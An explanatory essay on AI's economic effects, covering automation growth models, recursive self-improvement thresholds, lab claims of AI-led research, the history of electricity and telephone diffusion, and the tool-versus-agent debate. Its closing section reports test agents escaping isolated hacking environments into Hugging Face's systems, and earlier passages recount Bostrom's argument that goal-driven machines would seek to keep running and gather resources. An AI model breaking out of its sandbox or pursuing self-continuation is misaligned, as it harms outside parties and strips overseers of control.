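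These figures come from a preliminary draft dated 29 March 2026, and they have changed between versions. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti wrote that machines' productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than all other sources combined. The March draft compares machines with workers alone and puts the gap at 3 points or more. In February they told an online seminar that automation accounted for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The direction of the result has stayed the same in each revision, but its size is still unsettled.

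### Two simulations of the future

In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti let research depend on automation as well. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines much more productive and workers slightly more so. As machines get cheaper, firms give them more tasks. That raises output, which pays for more research.

Their exponents are $\lambda=1$ and $\varphi=-2$, which sum to −1, far below the threshold for AI researchers on fixed hardware. Growth accelerates anyway, because ideas make machines much more productive in this model. In the slower of their two versions, which continues the pattern of American business since 1950, a 1% larger stock of ideas makes machines about 4% more productive at their tasks. In the faster version, where the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, it makes them about 10% more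 productive. Jones and Tonetti combine these effects into one measure of feedback, which also has a threshold of 1. The measure is 0.95 in the slower version and 2.06 in the faster one.

In the slower version, growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. Its feedback measure of 0.95 implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but getting there would take far longer than a century. The same formula gives 9% at 0.90 and 49% at 0.98, so the eventual rate deserves little weight.

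They ran each version under three assumptions about the last human tasks: machines eventually take over all of them, people keep 3% forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the slower version, the three futures look the same for 75 years, so an economist could not use growth figures from the coming decades to tell which one to expect.

In the faster version, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes around 2060. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth never explodes and eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. The faster version is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast, because its growth starts at 4.2%, already roughly twice what the United States has averaged for more than a century.

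In slides of 1 May 2026, Jones forecasts 13% growth by 2040 in the faster version, up from 9.6% in the March draft. He calls this version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running improvement in computer chips. The slower version has barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.6%. Bayesian Investor, who read a later version of the paper, reports an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, down from 0.3 in the March draft. That would also explain the 19% gain that Conversable Economist reported. A lower elasticity would slow growth if nothing else changed, so Jones and Tonetti presumably revised other inputs too.

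Outsiders have read these results differently. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an early version of the paper, in which output is 4% higher by 2040, as an example of economists' caution, and attributes the gap between the two groups largely to weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, disputes that the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century in which the tasks left to humans shrank by about 2% a year, but their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others. The blogger expects robots that can do general labour about as well as people by around 2030. Once machines can do every task that growth requires, the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters, and the remaining limits would be things like energy.

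The point about the data is fair, but meeting the 2030 date would require automation to speed up enormously. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of the tasks in American business in 2023. To cut that to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year. The rate has been under 2% a year in business as a whole and about 4% in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor supports such a jump mainly with tests of thinking, such as the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and with the claim that physical skill will follow the same path. If robots lag by ten years, most of the disagreement with the "Moore's Law Everywhere" path disappears.

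Both sides also use a model in which research and the rest of the economy are automated together. If AI takes over AI research much sooner than it takes over nursing or plumbing, the idea production function for AI software is more useful than that model for forecasting the next few years.

### Whether AI is already improving itself fast enough

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute the last step, because a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate without growth in staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.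 The lead author works at METR, which tests AI systems.

Their $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on one basic training measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More efficient training yields a more capable model, and a more capable model may help find further efficiencies. Progress accelerates if

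$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}>1,$$

where $C$ is the capability of the models and each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity written first when the one written second rises by 1%. $\dot A$ is another way to write $dA/dt$. The term $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ is $\varphi$. The product that follows it takes the place of $\lambda$, and equals $\lambda$ only if a doubling of efficiency really does double the research effort.

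To quantify the condition, they rearranged it into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they estimated by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and found that the score rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. The third is how much each point on the index adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, each point must add more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

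Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At the time, studies had not clearly found that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

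Even 9% is probably too high. It rests on a survey in which employees rated the effect of their own company's product, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. METR surveyed technical workers and got answers of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% a point. Engineers' work is also only part of research effort, since laboratories spend heavily on chips. One estimate in the paper is that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If a fourfold gain applied to only that third, it would raise total effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

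The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The gain each index point must bring depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table holds the growth of research inputs at threefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 42% |
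| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% a point would already be enough, and the paper's main conclusion would reverse. But research inputs have probably sped up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable for research. But it also means that research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would imply a lower return to research and a higher threshold. The two effects are hard to compare because nobody outside the company knows how small the share was to begin with.

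### What could stall the loop

More and better AI researchers help only as long as the other things research needs keep up. Most AI research consists of running experiments on chips. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never reached a product, and the rest to the final training of released models. A system that proposes a thousand promising changes a day would still have to wait for chips to test them. People may also remain essential for choosing which hypothesis to test, as Jones expects.

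Many of the best algorithms may help only in very large training runs. If so, a fixed stock of chips would eventually be too small to benefit from further software improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also mention the opposite explanation, that researchers found algorithms for large runs because their companies kept buying chips, and would have found other kinds if the supply of chips had stopped.

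AI may also be good at improving only some parts of its own training. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free while people slowly improve the other. Total cost would quickly fall by about half, and then progress would return to its old pace because it would depend on the slow step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster.

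*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two features of real companies. Only some of the gains from a better model survive testing, review and release, and those that survive take time to improve research. A long delay slows improvement even when the feedback loop is strong. Human reviewers needn't weaken the loop much if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

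Revenue could also strengthen the loop. Companies can spend what they earn from better models on chips for experiments and training, so compute need not stay fixed. Individual companies already do this, and it resembles the machine workers whose earnings paid for their own copies. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their calculation because they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

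Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might have little effect on most of the economy. The abilities that improve AI training are only some of the abilities that customers pay for, and Cunningham and colleagues think progress in the training abilities is more likely to accelerate in the near term. They expect gains to concentrate in software, mathematics and games, where a computer can quickly check an answer. An AI company's research could then speed up enormously while little changed in hospitals or on building sites. However, such an AI might find a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, which could extend the acceleration to everything else.

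### Who measured what

The strongest evidence that AI contributes to its own improvement comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared its researchers' decisions in AI research with those of its models, and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because software can grow longer without getting better. The comparison of decisions is a better measure, but choosing between options that people have already framed is easier than working out the options.

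In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

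No independent group has checked these figures, and none could unless laboratories published more. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers, one of the numbers most needed to evaluate their condition. They ask companies to publish this figure, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

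Anthropic has also said that it finds no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which fits with Claude leading 26% of the research. If that is a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74% as long and progress would be about 35% faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the work instantly, or people would have to get much faster at the rest.

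## How fast electricity, telephones and AI spread

Faster laboratory research changes the rest of the economy only once other people use the results. American factories took about forty years after the first power station opened to get large productivity gains from electricity, and about half of American homes still had no telephone at the end of the Second World War. Whether AI will take as long depends on what slowed the spread of those two technologies.

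### One large motor, then many small ones

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared electricity with computers, which had not yet clearly raised measured productivity. He noted that 1900 was about as long after Edison's lamp and first central generating stations as 1990 was after Intel's first microprocessor. In 1900, electric motors supplied about 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery, and about 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

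In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineering journals of the period to work out how factories changed. In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

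The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. During the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A workshop could then face in any direction, and one department could work late without turning the shafts in the rest of the building.

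Other engineers wanted a motor on every machine, which would remove the shafts altogether. Machines could then stand in the order the work passed through them, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space where the belts had been. Walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so companies built lighter, single-storey plants.

Saving power was a minor reason to replace shafts with electric motors, because fuel for electricity made up about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. If fuel was 2% of a factory's costs, using a quarter less of it cut total costs by 0.5%. But manufacturers reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. The engineers who collected these reports were enthusiasts,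 and some of them sold motors, so the average gain was probably smaller than 20% to 30%.

### When the gains arrived

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also set the spread of motors beside measures of factory productivity.

| Year | Electric share of factory power capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
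|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The electric share rose about as much in the ten years before 1919 as in the ten years after, but output per hour rose by 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second. If motors alone had produced the gains, output per hour should have grown at much more similar rates in the two decades. After 1919, companies changed how they used the motors.

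David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found the same break in total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a run of unrelated inventions.

Ignorance explains little of the delay in switching to separate motors. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to give each group of machines its own motor, and by 1904 most observers expected individual motors to take over nearly all large tools. But factory owners had buildings and shafts that still worked, and replacing them early didn't pay. Power from the utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave companies a reason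 to build new plants. Some never did, and a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

Rising wages also helped electricity spread. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices within about a decade. This gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker just as electric motors made that possible. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other. So electrification did not have to take forty years, and cheaper power or higher wages might have sped it up.

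### Wires to the house

Households adopted electricity faster than the telephone, and radio faster than either. The years in this table come from *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a post on The Pietist Schoolman, a historian's blog.

| | 10% of US households | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1910 | 1924 | 1949 | 14 |
| Telephone | 1914 | 1946 | 1975 | 32 |
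| Radio | 1926 | 1931 | 1947 | 5 |
| Mobile phone | 1994 | 2000 | | 6 |
| Internet | 1994 | 2001 | | 7 |

Official counts fit these dates fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that 78.7% of occupied homes had electric light in 1940, and the Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* show that about one household in five had no telephone in 1960. In Mississippi, more than half had none.

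The time from invention to near-universal use depends on when the count starts. Toll (2019), in *U.S. Smartphone Penetration hit 90% 10x Faster than Flush Toilets*, cites figures of 50 years for electricity and 66 for the telephone to reach 90% of households. Counting from Edison's New York power station of 1882 and Bell's patent of 1876 instead gives 67 years for electricity and 99 for the telephone.

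Wiring explains much of the difference in how fast these technologies spread. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* attributes the telephone's slow spread to its wires and radio's rapid spread to having none. The World Economic Forum (2018) suggests that recent products spread quickly partly because they need less new infrastructure. But wiring can't explain why the telephone took so much longer than electricity, which also needed wires. A telephone was of little use until friends and shops had one, and many families gave theirs up in the Depression, when the share of households with a telephone fell from about 41% in 1930 to about 37% in 1940.

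The share of homes with a connection is also a poor measure of what people do with it. Half of American homes had electricity by 1924, but it was 1964 before half had a washing machine.

### Fibre that waited for traffic

Communication networks have also grown much faster than their use. In the late 1990s telephone companies and new entrants laid enormous amounts of optical fibre across the United States and under the oceans. Many relied on a claim by the telecoms company WorldCom, which the US Department of Commerce repeated in 1998, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T's laboratories, checked the claim against what networks carried and found that traffic had grown that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996 but had otherwise roughly doubled each year.

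Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year. Most of the new fibre had no customers when the boom ended. The network company Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July.

The fibre remained usable after its owners failed, and cheap capacity later helped video and cloud computing to spread. A glut of AI data centres would be less useful to later customers, because fibre lasts for decades and AI chips go out of date within a few years. The false figure also lasted because few outsiders could measure traffic. Today, most figures on AI use come from the companies that sell it.

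### Why measured productivity can dip first

Factories in the 1920s were benefiting from decades of trial and error that nobody had recorded as an investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalized this point in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a company adopts a general-purpose technology, it puts effort into new procedures, training and software that statisticians mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level while the effort lasts, and later rises faster than true productivity does. Plotted over time, the error is shaped like a J.

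For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each make one unit of output in a normal year. For two years, ten of them stop making products to redesign how the firm works. When they return, the redesign makes everyone 15% more productive.

| Year | Making products | Redesigning | Measured output per worker | With the redesign counted as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
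| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity first drops by 10% and then jumps by 28%, although the firm never became worse at anything. Even the 15% net gain is partly a return on the twenty worker-years the firm put in.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official level if the hidden investment that came with computers and software were counted. They estimated that investment from how far companies' market values exceeded their recorded assets, so an overpriced stock market would inflate the result.

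The J-curve also makes disappointing figures hard to interpret, because a firm reorganising around a valuable technology and a firm wasting money on a useless one both show lower productivity at first. Telling them apart early requires looking at what they are doing with their staff and procedures, which few surveys cover.

### The case for decades

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks he can forecast AI's economic effects from the history of earlier technologies, without following the technical details. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, he recalls that enthusiasts in the late 1990s said the internet had overturned the old economic rules. Economists replied that steam, electricity and personal computers had needed new processes and complementary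 equipment, and had taken decades to have a wide impact. Hanson thinks the economists were basically right then and will be right again. He grants that millions of people already pay for language models, but his claim is about effects large enough to appear in GDP growth or in the share of people who work.

The argument depends on AI belonging with the earlier general-purpose technologies, a loosely defined group. David and Wright noted that economists' lists of these technologies had come to include waterwheels, lasers and the factory system, and worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand". They wanted historians to explain each case from its own circumstances. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that Americans adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, but that information technology looked more revolutionary and came with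 a deeper productivity slowdown. By contrast, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defence of David's parallel between electrification and computerisation, offers evidence against sceptics who think the two have little in common.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give reasons specific to AI for expecting it to spread slowly. They call AI "normal" in a sense that includes electricity and the internet, so they don't deny that it could transform the economy, but they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They divide progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides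 with the same title as the paper, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and a slower adaptation of everything around the tool. Rapid invention doesn't shorten the later stages if they depend on how quickly organisations change, and safety rules slow them further in medicine or transport.

An article from the publisher O'Reilly applies the same view to business software. It predicts that developers will stop selling everyone the same package and instead work out each client's needs and generate software for a single team or even one person. It also predicts that this shift will take decades, at a pace that depends little on how fast AI improves.

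Narayanan and Kapoor kept to their thesis in a companion piece of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They found it strange that some readers had come to agree with them out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, since one product update is poor evidence about the path of a technology. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 are poor evidence against their thesis, and only evidence about diffusion can show it to be wrong.

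*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes good points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any previous technology has. That is mostly a disagreement about how far AI will eventually go, and does little to weaken the argument about speed.

AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, cites a large 2023 survey of researchers. The median estimates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is longer than electricity took to reach nearly every American home. The estimates are uncertain, however. A similar survey a year earlier put full automation at 2164,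 and changing the wording of the question can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years.

### Why AI might be quicker

Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, accepts that earlier technologies spread slowly but expects generative AI to have its effects sooner. In the passage that Hanson quotes, McAfee argues that AI reaches users over the internet, so it doesn't require new wiring in houses, and that people can use it in ordinary language, so they need little training.

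Hanson answers that adding economic value takes much more than being online and speaking English, and that many companies have struggled to do it. Household history supports McAfee on the narrower point that a technology can spread quickly without new infrastructure. Radio went from a tenth to half of American homes in five years because it needed no new lines. But a family only had to find a place for a radio, while a factory had to reorganize around electric motors.

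A stronger reply is that AI could do the reorganising. Engineers had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but a capable AI could itself plan a new workflow, rewrite the software and train the staff. A reader of Hanson's post raised this possibility but thought it was a long way off. If it happened, the slowest stage of adoption would speed up as the technology improved.

The history of factory electrification weakens this reply. Engineers knew by 1904 what the best layout would probably be, but manufacturers still waited for old plants to wear out, power to get cheaper and credit to become easy. Better advice would not have removed those obstacles. In a modern company the comparable obstacles are long contracts, legal liability and managers who would lose their departments. New companies have fewer of them. The Keating Wheel Company could lay out its Connecticut plant around motors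 in 1897 because it was building from scratch. An AI-based firm can start with far less capital than a bicycle factory needed, so AI may spread faster through new firms displacing old ones than through old firms reorganizing.

### Access, use and reorganisation

Some figures on AI measure how many people have access to it, others how much they use it, and others whether organisations have reorganised around it.

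Access to AI has spread faster than electricity or the telephone did. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users a year later, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026, or about one person in nine worldwide. This settles the argument about networks in McAfee's favour. The comparison with wiring a house is unfair in one way, though, because a person can become a weekly user for free by typing one question.

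The US Census Bureau regularly surveys companies about their use of AI, and the results depend heavily on the wording. The bureau originally asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Late in 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, which also covers a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot, and about 18% said yes. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in a few months.

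Counting only responses to the new wording, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If that pace holds, half of firms will use AI by about 2030 or 2031. Motors took ten years to go from a quarter to half of factory power, so AI is probably spreading about twice as fast. But the motor figures weight each factory by its horsepower, while the Census counts a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each. A firm can also answer yes if a single employee uses AI once every two weeks.

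Access to AI has spread much further than heavy use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share must have grown now that AI systems work on tasks for hours at a time, but there is still a gap between having a tool and relying on it, as there was when homes had electric light but not yet washing machines.

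Reorganisation is the hardest to see. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year before. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the J-curve, in which companies pay for change in the early years before they benefit from it, but it would also fit if agents weren't worth much. The 37% figure can't settle the matter because it doesn't measure the size of the effect, which could have grown a great deal while the share of companies reporting one stayed the same.

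Software should be the easiest place for AI to reorganise work, because the product is digital, the workers are used to new tools, and writing code is among the things AI does best. Yet Demirer, Musolff and Yang found rises of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases, which implies that each release now takes up to about twice as much coding activity as before. Companies seem to be putting the extra code through their old routines for review and release, much as the first electric mills used new motors to drive their old shafts. If AI can reorganise companies by itself, the first sign should be software releases catching up with coding activity.

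### The power that AI needs

AI reaches its users over existing lines, but the data centres that run it need new power supplies. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is about two-fifths of the annual output of the Grand Coulee Dam, which took from 1933 to 1942 to build and produces about 20.2 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030.

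The supply of electricity limits heavy use of AI much more than it limits access. A short chatbot answer typically takes very little electricity, and the amount keeps falling as models become more efficient. An AI system that works all day on a company's accounts, making several attempts at each task, uses far more. Roughly the power stations that exist now could supply a world where everyone occasionally asks a chatbot for help. If companies reorganise around AI that works continuously, its spread will depend partly on how quickly utilities can build generators, transformers and transmission lines, which take years to plan and connect.

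## A service that acts on its own

AI companies use the word "agent" for an AI that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and making choices without approval of each one. If a customer asks an agent for the cheapest sensible flight to Lisbon, it may search several sites, reject a fare with a bad connection, enter a card number and accept the airline's terms, although the customer specified none of those steps. Electricity and telephone networks don't make such choices. Electricity heats a kettle because people built the kettle and switched it on, and a telephone line carries an order to a warehouse only after someone places it.

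Older services do make some choices. A thermostat turns on the boiler while the family is away, and a telephone exchange picks a route for each call without consulting the caller. But engineers fixed those options in advance, and the caller has the same conversation whichever route the exchange picks. Nobody lists an agent's options in advance, and different choices can give the buyer very different results, so the buyer relies on the agent's judgement, as a client relies on a builder's.

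### Whether agency comes with the intelligence

A language model on its own only estimates how likely each possible next token is after a given text. To make an agent, a developer adds ordinary software that prompts the model for a next step, carries it out, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again. The same model can answer one question for one customer and run a long project for another. On this view, agency comes from the added software, and a supplier could leave it out.

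The opposing view is that training makes AIs more agentic. Companies improve their models by giving them long, difficult tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds, which also reinforces persistence and finding ways round obstacles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, take this position in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

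*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) made the fullest case for the packaging view. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought that people who worried about advanced AI had modelled it on the only intelligent things they knew, creatures with lives and purposes of their own, while AI companies were building systems that perform tasks for customers. In a 2018 talk published by Effective Altruism, he described a service as something done "in bounded time with bounded resources".

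His main example is translation. A superb translation system might need to know psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is only to turn one text into another. If developers train it for quality and low cost, any computing it uses for something else is waste, so more training should make it focus more narrowly on translating. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes a hypothetical Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated puns better than any native speaker but is still a translation app.

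The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible one. He also argued that a machine with an open-ended goal would have reason to keep itself running and to gather money and computing power, since these help with nearly any goal. Drexler replied that, by the same argument, intelligence can go with small goals. A system that only has to finish a translation by noon has no reason to keep itself running after that.

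Drexler also thought that rapid progress did not require a machine that rewrites itself. Separate services could suggest designs, test them and monitor the results, and together produce better services. AI software research could then move quickly without a single agent in charge. He conceded that people would want systems that plan and act in the world, and that competition in markets and war would push them to let machines make fast tactical decisions. He expected much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people have time to weigh advice.

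In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares the arrangement he wants to the organisations that put people on the Moon. Competing systems propose plans, people choose among them, specialised systems do parts of the work within fixed budgets, and others check the results. He thinks these systems are unlikely to conspire because designers can give them opposing roles and different training.

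### What buyers prefer

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Gwern Branwen wrote before Drexler's report, argued that services of this kind would lose out to agents. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had pointed out that Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive. He thought very capable AI could also show its results without acting on them.

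Gwern's first objection is economic. People want to be at their destination, and they accept directions as a substitute. Requiring a person to approve each step also limits the speed of the whole system. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed. Checking also costs money, and in the law firm example it cost far more than the tokens. The firm would save money by skipping the check whenever the average loss from an undetected mistake is below the figure in the last column.

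| Answers that are right | Cost of a good answer with checking | Loss per mistake below which checking doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.24 | about $22 |
| 99% | $2.04 | about $200 |
| 99.9% | $2.02 | about $2,000 |

As models become more reliable, buyers have reason to let them do more valuable work unsupervised. The table includes only the buyer's losses, but an agent's mistakes can also harm other people.

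Gwern's second objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and when to look something up. He adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can match any tool by only answering, and it does better wherever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to stop acting, which is the assumption that events in 2026 made most doubtful.

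The market of 2026 supports Gwern's view of what buyers want. OpenAI sells the coding agent Codex and offers customers teams of agents that divide up a task. According to Cheeky Pint's summary of the October interview, Altman thinks businesses must adapt as personal agents replace web forms and mobile apps. McKinsey's survey also shows a growing share of large companies scaling up agents. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) envisages agents as people's "faithful representatives", able to negotiate on their behalf. But there is little demand for a spreadsheet that acts unprompted, and many customers still pay for a single answer.

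Drexler was closer on the form these products would take. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Many of those services are now agents, usually with an assigned task and permissions. The packaging question therefore matters more than it did in 2019, because the safety of these products depends on whether the agents keep to their tasks and permissions.

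Buyers want an AI system that can work unsupervised but does only what they meant. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who doubted that a slave could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. If an AI system had interests, so that things could go well or badly for it, selling its work by the token would be less like selling electricity and more like hiring out a worker who is unpaid and cannot resign. Nobody knows whether any present system has interests, and a refusal or a complaint is weak evidence, since models learn to produce both from human writing. Drexler takes the welfare of models seriously, but warns against assuming either that they must be like people or that they must be mere machines. Even if AI systems had interests, suppliers could still charge by usage, just as stables hire out horses by the hour although the law forbids cruelty to them. But unlike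 a power company, the supplier would owe something to the system it sells as well as to the customer.

### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI never meant to release the research model chiefly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and acknowledges that agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

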